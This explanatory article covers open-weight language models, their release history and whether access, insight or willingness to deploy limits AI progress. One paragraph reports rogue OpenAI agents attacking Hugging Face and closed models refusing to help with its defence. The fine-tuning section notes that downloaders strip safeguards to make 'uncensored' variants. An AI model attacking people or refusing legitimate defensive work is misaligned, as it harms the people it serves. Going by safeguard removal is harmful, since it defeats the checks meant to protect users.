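# Open-weight language models and whether access, insight or willingness to deploy limits AI progress

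## What open-weight models are, and what it means for something to limit progress

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. ChatGPT runs on closed models, while DeepSeek and Kimi, both Chinese, are families of open-weight models. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months on average, according to *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements from the research institute Epoch AI.

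A great deal of capability is therefore freely available, which raises the question of what holds AI progress back. Some people think good ideas are scarce, as is the courage to bet on them before they have worked. Others think there are too few chips and skilled people. Still others think the main problem is that people are unwilling to release and use what already exists. These groups can easily argue past one another, because "progress" has two meanings and "limit" is vaguer than it sounds.

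### What weights are

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It turns the text into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers with a fixed set of other numbers, layer after layer, until the last layer produces the probabilities. The fixed numbers are called weights, or parameters.

Before training, the weights are random. During training, the developer's computers process trillions of words, compare the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later rounds of training do something similar with graded answers instead of raw text. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, and they contain whatever the model has learned.

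The result is a large file. Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters and takes up more than 600 gigabytes, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models — and the strongest US rivals*. Producing such a file takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying it takes almost none, and nobody can recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this irreversibility as the central difficulty in governing open-weight releases.

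### Running, fine-tuning, inspecting, reproducing

With a closed model, users send text to someone else's computers and get text back. The developer sets the price and the rules, and can retire the model. Governments can also restrict access. In the summer of 2026, customers outside the United States briefly lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) counts this episode among American export controls. Neither developers nor governments can remotely shut off a downloaded model, but its user has to find the hardware to run it, and the largest models need far more than a personal computer.

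*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from the software analyst firm RedMonk, describes how Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository for models, responded to an attack by rogue OpenAI agents. Hugging Face tried closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their built-in guardrails made them refuse, so it used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

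Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller set of one's own examples, so that its weights shift towards a particular job. Some closed developers sell this as a service. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) points out that OpenAI's customers had to put their data on OpenAI's servers and accept limits on what they could train for. People who download a model's weights face no such technical limits, and they can also train away its safeguards. Hugging Face's list of trending models includes "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's latest release, which other people modified and posted.

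With open weights, researchers can read every number in the file and record what happens inside the model as it runs, neither of which a closed model allows. But the weights don't show them what text the model was trained on, which limits what they can learn by inspection. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model's frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from Nigerian English in the training text, though outsiders can only guess.

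And weights alone do not let anyone rebuild the model. For that one needs the training data, the training code and the settings. Nobel and colleagues compare training to lossy compression: the weights retain a trace of the data, and no one can run the process backwards to recover it. Their test case is Llama, the model family of Facebook's owner Meta. Could a brilliant engineer outside Meta have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3? They say no, because that engineer could tinker with the existing weights but could not retrain from the original data or change the underlying design. (An outsider with enough data and chips could of course train a rival from scratch. Llama 2's weights would just not be much of a head start.)

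A fully open-source model comes with data and code as well as weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* sets the standard as the freedom to use, study, share and modify a system, and argues that weights without data or code don't meet it. Very few prominent models do, and most of what people call "open-source AI" is only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. Some developers do release fully open work. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes training data and intermediate checkpoints alongside its weights, and a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

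Licences can also restrict what people do with the weights they download. Llama 3.2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's consent. Alibaba released its mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, but put commercial restrictions on the far larger version, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. It is unclear how much legal force these terms have. RedMonk notes that courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights.

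### How many there are, and who makes them

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models late in 2026, up from a little over two million at the end of 2025. This count overstates the number of distinct language models because it includes image generators, speech models and many variants of the same few originals. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported that about half of the site's models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and that the top 200 models, roughly 0.01% of the total, drew 49.6% of all downloads.

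Narrower counts give a better idea of the range of models people can realistically choose from, which is still large. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 mainline language models released since ChatGPT. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index, lists 817 models from 270 organisations.

Counts of derivatives, the models that people build on top of someone else's, vary with the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba reported over 300,000 in August. Any of these counts would make Qwen the most common starting point in the field.

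The leading models come from a much smaller group. The table gives a selection from *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The score is the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, office work, science and factual knowledge. Most large models now consist of many specialised blocks and use only a few of them for any given word. The "active" parameters are the ones in use at a time.

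| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
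| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | not listed | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA (US) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores well above the other open-weight models, so it isn't typical even of the good ones. Size only loosely predicts quality. Mistral's model has twice as many parameters as DeepSeek's but scores lower. Chinese developers made most of the top models. RedMonk observes that American developers have tended to release smaller models that run on local hardware, though Inkling is an exception.

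### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers once released language model weights by default, as OpenAI did with GPT-1 in 2018. The argument over openness began in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, citing the risk of spam and abuse. It released smaller versions first and the full model nine months after announcing it. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private in 2020, and much of the industry then did the same.

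Outsiders then built their own. In 2022 EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, released GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. That same year Meta released OPT, and an international collaboration of about a thousand researchers released BLOOM. Both matched the size of GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier with roughly 175 billion parameters.

Open-weight models spread more widely with Meta's next model, Llama, partly by accident. Meta announced Llama on February 24, 2023, with weights for approved researchers only, and by March 3 someone had leaked them to the public (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but on July 18 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Mistral's models and later versions of Llama were the leading open-weight models over the next two years.

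DeepSeek then released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20% within days, and other Chinese companies began releasing open models in earnest. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn.

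Few developers have kept to one policy. OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025 with gpt-oss but kept its best models closed. Meta went the other way in 2026, releasing Muse Spark as a closed model, though it later promised to open it. Moonshot still publishes weights but attached a stricter licence to K3 than to K2. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen3 model closed but released the weights of the equivalent in the 3.8 series. RedMonk counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion, and suspects that uncertain economics explain some of the retreats from openness. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, made the commercial case against release: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

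### Two kinds of progress, four candidate limits

Progress can mean improvement in the frontier, the most capable models at a given date, or wider use of AI. Either can happen without the other. When OpenAI finally released the full GPT-2, the frontier did not move, because the model already existed, but many more people could use it. A laboratory that trains a more capable model and keeps it to itself advances the frontier without widening use. Comparisons that leave out unreleased models therefore refer to the "public frontier". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes steady gains in capability but very uneven uptake, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

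Four things might limit either kind of progress. *Access* is having the necessary weights, computing power, data and skilled people. *Insight* is knowing which approach will work, including knowing that it can work at all. *Conviction* is readiness to commit large resources to an approach before anyone has shown that it works. *Willingness to deploy* is a developer's readiness to release a finished model and an organisation's readiness to use it.

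Conviction and willingness to deploy are both matters of will, but a company can have the conviction to spend billions training a model and still decline to release it. One party's willingness to release a model also determines whether others have access to it. Outsiders lacked GPT-2 for those nine months in 2019 only because OpenAI was unwilling to release it.

### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose increase alone would speed progress, because the others are already in surplus. The simplest model of this is

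output = min(access, insight, will)

where each input stands for the amount of output it could support, and "will" means conviction if the output is a better frontier and willingness to deploy if the output is wider use. The smallest of the three sets the total.

An imaginary laboratory has enough chips and staff for 12 projects in a year, knows of 3 approaches that would work, and has leaders prepared to back 5. Its output is min(12, 3, 5) = 3 successful projects. Doubling the chips and staff leaves output at min(24, 3, 5) = 3, and the new hardware sits idle. Doubling the insight instead, to 6 workable approaches, raises output to min(12, 6, 5) = 5, because the leaders' willingness to back projects then becomes the limit.

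Access itself has several parts, and the same logic applies to them: access = min(weights, computing power, data, skilled people). An open release raises only the first term. A university group that already has more models than it can run gains nothing from another, though it could still rightly complain of poor access.

The model is crude and has important flaws. One flaw is that inputs can partly replace one another in practice, but the model assumes they can't. A laboratory that doesn't know which idea is right can use spare chips to try many. A clever training method reduces the number of chips needed. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, replaces some of the data and experiments that the stronger model required.

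How much this matters depends on how easily the inputs replace one another. If output is the geometric mean of the three inputs (the cube root of their product), substitution is fairly easy. Doubling any one input then raises output by 26%, however plentiful that input already was, and no single constraint binds. The harmonic mean (three divided by the sum of the reciprocals) lies between the geometric mean and the strict minimum. With the laboratory's figures of 12, 3 and 5, it implies that doubling access adds about 7% and doubling insight about 37%. Under the strict minimum, the gains were zero and 67%. So "access is in surplus" should usually mean that more access would help a little, but much less than more of another input.

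Ties are another problem. If insight and will both stand at 3, raising either one alone changes nothing, so neither is the single binding constraint even though the laboratory is short of both. The inputs also have no common unit, and nobody can count a laboratory's workable ideas in advance. In practice, one has to infer the binding constraint from what happens when one input changes and the others don't, which seldom occurs.

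Finally, what limits progress differs between actors, and adding up their resources hides this. Suppose laboratory X has enough access for 10 projects but enough insight for only 2, laboratory Y has the reverse, and willingness to deploy limits neither. Each completes 2 projects, for a total of 4, even though their combined access and combined insight would each be enough for 12. If Y publishes what it knows, X can complete 10 projects instead of 2. Releasing X's weights would help Y only if Y lacked weights, and would leave it at 2 projects if it lacked chips.

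## The view that insight and conviction are scarce

Some people think that many groups usually already have the means to build a better model, but that insight and conviction are scarce. This claim is about the frontier and has little to do with wider use. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent essayist Gwern Branwen, presents the view most fully.

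### Why Google did not build GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, but its design dated from 2018 and it learned from internet text in the same way. The extra size brought abilities that nobody had built in. Users could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as unscrambling words or translating English, and GPT-3 could often do the task without further training.

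Gwern wondered why Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had not got there first and did not seem to be following. They had the chips, the budgets and the people. In his reading, DeepMind believed that general intelligence would come from finding the right algorithms and assembling them module by module, on the model of a mammal's brain. Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculation. OpenAI was betting on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become steadily more intelligent as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more compute. Rivals could have copied GPT-3 fairly easily, Gwern thought, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions", which "no amount of money or GPUs can ever cure". (GPUs are the chips that most developers train on.)

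He supported this with two quotations. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that the only atomic secret anyone might have kept was that a bomb was possible. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer", and Wiener expected others to need only a few years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the early days of deep learning that the ideas already existed, and that once there was enough data and compute, the missing piece was "conviction" that mixing them would work.

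In 2021 EleutherAI, the volunteer collective behind GPT-NeoX, defended its plan to build and release an open equivalent of GPT-3. It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build: "The only secret was that it was possible." EleutherAI expected well-funded imitators to build one anyway, and OpenAI itself estimated its lead at about six months at best. EleutherAI also argued that release would let safety researchers without much money study the inside of a large model. But it said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because no one could know what such a model might do.

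Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The recipe for GPT-3 was public.
2. Following it would have cost little by the standards of a large company.
3. The companies that could have followed it did not.
4. So what they lacked was belief.

### What a believer had to believe

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings, the formula relating loss to training compute was

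L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute would bring the loss down to 1.24.

The curve is very flat. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about a tenth, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times the compute. Gwern was impressed that the curve showed no sign of bending. He had expected returns to fall off at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that and its loss still followed the curve.

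But people buy a model for what it can do, not for its loss. The blogger nostalgebraist set out the enthusiasts' other assumptions in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). They assumed that loss would keep falling as developers added compute and data, without new ideas. They also assumed that it could fall until only the true randomness of text was left, and that a model which predicted text that well would need most human abilities, since the text includes mathematics textbooks and arguments between economists. Finally, they assumed that ability would rise fast enough for an affordable increase in compute to make a noticeable difference.

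nost accepted everything except that last step. On most tests in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Either prompting hid most of what GPT-3 could do, or the additional size had bought very little, and prompting alone could not settle which. nost expected larger models to be useful but "banal", and no smarter in any fundamental way than GPT-2.

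That forecast was wrong. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, lists proving new theorems and writing entire codebases among the things developers now train models to do. The doubt was still reasonable, and Beren's account of how models improved partly supports it. As models grew, getting better at predicting random web pages helped less and less with hard mathematics, which is rare on the web. Besides making models bigger, developers had to choose and manufacture training text that was closer to the skills they wanted.

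Gwern admitted that the theoretical case had never convinced him before GPT-3, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that these abilities would appear where they did. Loss is still a poor guide to particular skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on practical tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. A company in 2020 could therefore estimate what loss its money would buy, but not what the model would be able to do, so investing took conviction as well as insight.

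### How public and how cheap the recipe was

The GPT-3 paper described the model's design and data, but OpenAI did not release or explain the training software, and splitting a model of that size across many chips is difficult engineering. In April 2021, a group including Nvidia engineers published methods and code that filled much of the gap, and several later developers relied on them.

There is also a more general reason to doubt that "make it bigger" was ever the whole recipe. Beren argues that scaling works only when five things are good enough at once:

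- a training objective that the model cannot satisfy by a shortcut
- data with ever subtler patterns left to learn
- a design that stays numerically stable as it grows
- an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that keeps making progress
- the infrastructure to run it all

If any one of these hidden requirements is not met, a bigger model performs little better. Beren thinks this is why the field did not discover scaling at once, even though anyone can try making a small model somewhat larger. Some of the disbelief Gwern complained about may therefore have been a fair response to experiments that had failed.

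By 2020 the components needed to build a model like GPT-3 existed, and Google was well placed to combine them because its researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses. So the method was public enough for the rivals Gwern had in mind to follow. EleutherAI went further and wrote that if volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, "then just about anyone can". Its own attempt, GPT-NeoX, stopped far short of GPT-3's size because the group didn't have enough chips.

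Gwern put GPT-3's training run at about $5 million. The most careful later figures come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's case studies of nine models for Rethink Priorities. Cottier estimated $12 million for the final run and $49 million including experiments and failed attempts, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. The larger estimate is about ten times Gwern's figure but still a small sum for Google, so the premise holds for Google and DeepMind, though not for a university or a start-up.

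Gwern also made the much bolder claim that the world could have afforded to build GPT-3 "decades ago" if it had devoted its computers and scientific budgets to the job. The computing power required counts against this. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which would occupy a 10-petaflop/s machine for a full year even at perfect efficiency. The first supercomputer to reach that speed, Japan's K computer, did so in 2011.

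Gwern's own footnotes give an example of conviction without enough compute. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, was a graduate student at Berkeley in about 1981 when Geoffrey Hinton came to talk about neural networks. Norvig and some fellow students then built one. On its first real problem it ran overnight and for another day without settling on an answer, and they gave up. Gwern estimates that the whole attempt used about 0.8 milliseconds of a 2020 GPU's time. The students were keen, but they had far too little computing power, and none of them could have guessed how much more they needed. Sutskever allowed for this in his remark by putting conviction third, after data and compute. Wiener did too, since he expected the bomb to spread quickly because laboratories and able scientists were already everywhere.

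### What DeepMind was doing in the meantime

Gwern judged who was following OpenAI by what they published. On October 26, 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that nobody had announced anything close to it. No comparable model exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which predated GPT-3.

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, for 920 hours in November and December 2020. It finished seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and Gopher was better than GPT-3. DeepMind did not publish it until December 2021, so for a year anyone applying Gwern's test would have wrongly counted DeepMind among the unbelievers.

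OpenAI would have failed the same test in early 2020. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner than it did and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. When developers have reasons to keep quiet about their successes, a lack of announcements is weak evidence about what they believe.

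Gwern was partly right about DeepMind, however. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, joined from OpenAI in October 2019, and work on larger language models for use in safety research began soon afterwards. According to Irving, GPT-3 then gave the organisation a push. Some people at DeepMind believed in larger language models before GPT-3, but the company committed more firmly after seeing OpenAI's results.

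EleutherAI's evidence has the opposite weakness. EleutherAI listed six systems to show that well-funded developers were acquiring GPT-3's capabilities, but two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3 and were far smaller. A third, Google's Switch Transformer, used only a small part of its parameters for each word, and Gwern had refused to count such models as comparable.

### Belief, or other priorities?

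Cottier's case studies come closest to a direct test of the view, and they support it for the two organisations Gwern named. Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google seemed "bottlenecked by the insight" of how useful GPT-3-like models are and how predictably they improve with scale. Engineering skill, data and computing power were already well within their capacity. Google took about 18 months to produce a model that beat GPT-3, more than twice as long as DeepMind. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models there, said that research labs like Google clearly had the resources to build such a model earlier, but that it was unclear whether it would have been a priority.

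The same study, though, found that the main obstacle across all the GPT-3-like models was access to compute, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. The argument from belief therefore explains the behaviour of two very rich laboratories, but not that of the hundreds of organisations that could not have built GPT-3 however firmly they believed in it.

Even among rich laboratories, it is hard to distinguish a lack of insight from a lack of conviction. Researchers at DeepMind may have understood the promise of larger language models about as well as those at OpenAI, and OpenAI may just have been more willing to bet on them. That willingness depends on what else a laboratory's staff could be doing. Suppose a bet costs $50 million and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. A laboratory with nothing better for its staff to do should take the bet if the chance of success is above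 5%. If the same staff would otherwise produce work worth $200 million, the threshold rises to 25%. If two laboratories in these positions both put the chance at 15%, only the first will bet, and outsiders will attribute the difference to courage.

Something like this probably happened in 2020. Gwern himself remarks that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to regret if scaling failed. DeepMind had a decade of work on game-playing systems and secure funding from Google, so it had less need to gamble on scaling, whatever it thought of the odds.

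One way to measure how scarce the insight was is to estimate how long OpenAI would have had it to itself if it had published nothing. Rethink Priorities estimates that someone else would have discovered either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. The estimate is rough because it relies on earlier trends in training compute and the recollections of a few researchers. OpenAI did see something that its richest rivals had not acted on, but by this estimate it brought the discovery forward by only months.

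Another problem is that people remember conviction when it turns out to be right. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls his former enthusiasm for automated architecture search, in which software uses compute to look for better network designs. He came to think that all of that compute would have been better spent on enlarging a standard model. The people who worked on architecture search had plenty of conviction, but their idea was wrong, and more conviction would only have led them to waste more compute.

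### How belief spread

Another reason to doubt EleutherAI's claim that nearly all of the effect came with the paper is that hardly anyone noticed the paper. OpenAI wrote it in a deliberately dull style and published it without the usual blog post. Searches for GPT-3 stayed close to zero for about six weeks, then shot up in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of the model writing working software.

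Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free training software. It is unclear how much the July excitement influenced decisions at DeepMind or Google, which may have learned about GPT-3 early through their own contacts. Still, the GPT-3 paper seems to have made Wiener's secret public, and the demonstrations seem to have led people to act on it.

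Full belief in scaling took longer still. By May 2022 several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, but Gwern still called scaling "a minority paradigm" to which most researchers were indifferent or hostile. In notes he added later, he calls the launch of ChatGPT at the end of that year the real "Sputnik moment". Google then merged its two AI laboratories and told the combined group to concentrate on a competitor, which became Gemini. This is about as close as the history comes to a case where only conviction changed, because Google had much the same chips and staff as before but was using them differently within months. Gwern says the reorganisation ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model trained to play games, chat and control a robot.

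ChatGPT contained no new insight about scale. Gwern describes it as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient interface. Google's leaders changed course because of a product the public could use, so their conviction came from another company's willingness to deploy.

### When everyone believes

Before the 2020s, most researchers looked to new architectures for progress, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Scaling is now, in Beren's words, "the foundation of the entire AI industry". Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team, whose job is to work out "how to turn compute into smarter models", as its head, Ted Moskovitz, says in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach estimates that more than a trillion dollars has been spent on the scaling thesis. Conviction about scale may have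 been scarce in 2020, but it isn't now, and more of it would do little to advance the frontier.

It has become unpopular to argue that scaling is losing its effect. According to Dubach, Sara Hooker's paper *On the slow death of scaling* points out that small recent models beat much larger old ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons show that data and training methods have improved a great deal, but not that size has stopped helping, because the smaller model is also newer. Beren thinks better data accounts for much of the difference.

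Defenders of this view can still argue that insight matters in choosing what to scale, since that choice has changed several times. Developers went from adding parameters to adding data, then to improving the data, and then to reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts at a task) and longer reasoning before each answer. Beren notes that clear scaling laws exist only for the original relationship between model size, the amount of a fixed kind of text, and loss. For everything since, developers have relied on a looser faith that more of a well-designed input will help.

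Reasoning models are the best candidate for a second case like GPT-3. In late 2024, there were reports that scaling had stalled because larger models were gaining less on hard tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that techniques like those behind OpenAI's o3 meant scaling was continuing, and that one now had to count the compute a model uses after training as well as during it (quoted in Willison 2024). OpenAI was the first to act on this insight, but DeepSeek followed with R1 within months.

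Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, fit the pattern less well. The idea was no secret. In 2020 Gwern described a giant model that learns and plans across thousands of tasks, and in 2022 he expected general-purpose agents to arrive suddenly. Finding examples to learn from has been harder, because few people write down every step of building a large program or pursuing a research project. Beren describes a huge industry that now pays people to do such work and record their reasoning, alongside software that generates artificial examples. Beren also thinks infrastructure is often the largest practical challenge, now that researchers have settled most of the other questions about how to scale. These are shortages of data and engineering, so they count as limits on access.

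Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, may be the idea that most resembles scaling in 2019. Gwern predicted in 2022 that large models would simply acquire this ability if developers kept training them on new experience. In 2025 he added that research still strongly supported the prediction and that nobody yet used the method in practice. Perhaps a laboratory will bet on it and the others will have to catch up. But he also predicted in 2022 that scale would make image models robust to deliberately misleading inputs, and by 2025 researchers had dropped that line of work without showing whether he was right.

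## The view that computing power and skilled people are scarce

By the summer of 2020, anyone could read how OpenAI had built GPT-3, but few organisations could pay for the chips to build a similar model, and fewer still employed people who had trained one. Those who think access is the scarce input believe that AI ideas normally spread quickly through papers, while computing power and experienced engineers remain scarce. Their claim is mainly about the frontier and how many developers can get near it. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities provides the most detailed evidence for this claim, though it also found that DeepMind and Google lacked insight.

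### How long it took to copy GPT-3

Cottier spent about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022, tracing how nine language models came to exist. He interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models, and estimated the training compute, cost and team size behind each model. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text one piece at a time, used all its parameters for every piece, and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and PanGu-alpha (which Huawei built with Chinese research institutions), were clearly weaker.

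Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained the same design from random weights and came within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The first model to meet that standard was Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It only just qualified, scoring about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks. People who used OPT complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note saying that they were very likely right and that he would probably no longer count OPT as a successful replication, so 23 months is, if anything, an underestimate of how long replication took.

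Before OPT, other developers had matched or beaten GPT-3 with designs of their own, but none had made their weights widely available. Even OPT's largest version went only to researchers who applied for it. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration that included one. As far as he could tell, no university, volunteer group or government laboratory had built one alone.

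The table compares the original with the copy. The ranges are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

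The totals are much less certain than the figures for the final runs. To get them, Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much compute as its final run, with a range of two to five. He based that multiplier on his own intuition and one expert's opinion.

Faster chips, and fuller use of them, explain most of the fall in cost. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which peak at 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used the newer A100, which peaks at 312 trillion and cost about the same to rent by 2022. Meta also reported getting 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, against 21% for GPT-3. Together, the two improvements (2.5 × 2.24) give a factor of about 5.6, not far from the sevenfold drop, though developers measure the share of theoretical speed in different ways.

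The last row of the table is evidence against the view that compute was what mattered. Meta needed 78 days to produce OPT, 33 of them for training, and published about four months later, so it must have started roughly 16 months after the GPT-3 paper. It could have afforded $6 million, or even $49 million, at any point in those months. Cheaper chips and free training software made the job easier in the meantime, but some of the delay was surely because Meta did not yet want an open copy of GPT-3.

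### Why compute ranks first

Cottier ranks compute ahead of expertise largely because of cost. He estimates that compute for an average GPT-3-like project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Compute also cost about 31 times as much as gathering the raw text for GPT-3's training set. The organisations that succeeded all had between $1 million and $10 million to spend on chips, while the ideas cost them almost nothing.

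PanGu-alpha may show what happens when compute runs short. It had about 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Cottier thought it about equally likely that they had run out of time, run out of money, or hit a technical fault they couldn't fix, so the case is weak evidence that a shortage of money in particular holds developers back.

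Expertise comes second because training at this scale takes specialised engineers. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that universities had trouble hiring engineers to write the code, and that the work didn't fit the incentives of a PhD student. By Cottier's count, about 40% of the people on a typical team worked on infrastructure. He estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, including finding out why a run had gone wrong. Apart from BLOOM, whose core group is hard to count, every successful team had ten or more people.

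But a budget shows what was expensive, which isn't the same as what was scarce. Ten engineers on $150,000 a year cost only $750,000 for six months, but that money doesn't help much if the only people who can do the job already work at OpenAI or Google. Cottier concedes that talent can be the bottleneck even where salaries are a small part of the total cost. So the cost figures are better evidence that access was a serious obstacle than that he ranked its parts in the right order.

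They also don't settle whether money was what held most organisations back. Cottier guessed that thousands of companies, and most states, could have paid for a GPT-3-like model, but he found only 13 such models by September 2022, including GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had raised $34.5 million when it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, and it probably spent a few million of that on training. It finished the model about a year after the GPT-3 paper. Many larger companies had more money but didn't try to train a model like this.

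A defender of the access view can reply that a company may have enough money to train a large model but be unable to justify spending it. A company with $30 million and no experience of large models would have been reckless to spend a fifth of it on one. For organisations without their own money, outside help made training possible. French state agencies, for example, gave the BLOOM project a compute grant worth about $3.4 million.

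### How far skill can replace money

An experienced team wastes less compute, so it needs a smaller budget. Cottier's model of this trade-off amounts to

budget = list price × K × D / U

The list price is what GPT-3's training operations would cost on rented A100s running at their full theoretical speed, with no discount and no mistakes, or about $820,000 at 2022 prices. K is the total compute a project uses divided by the compute in its final run, so a team that needs many experiments has a high K. D is the fraction of the list price the team pays for its hardware. U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed the team achieves.

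A leading laboratory might need only K = 2, own its chips, which Cottier treats as D = 0.3, and reach U = 0.5. Its budget would then be $820,000 × 2 × 0.3 / 0.5, or just under $1 million. A less experienced team might have K = 5, D = 0.63 (Google's discount for a one-year commitment) and U = 0.3. Its budget for the same model would be about $8.6 million.

Cottier estimated that a budget of about $2 million (range $0.5–5 million) would have been enough only for the top three to seven laboratories in the world. About $10 million (range $3–30 million) would have been enough for a team of four with a combined two years of full-time experience with billion-parameter models. He was 70% confident in this general picture. He thought such a team could get $10 million only by working in an industry laboratory or finding a sponsor.

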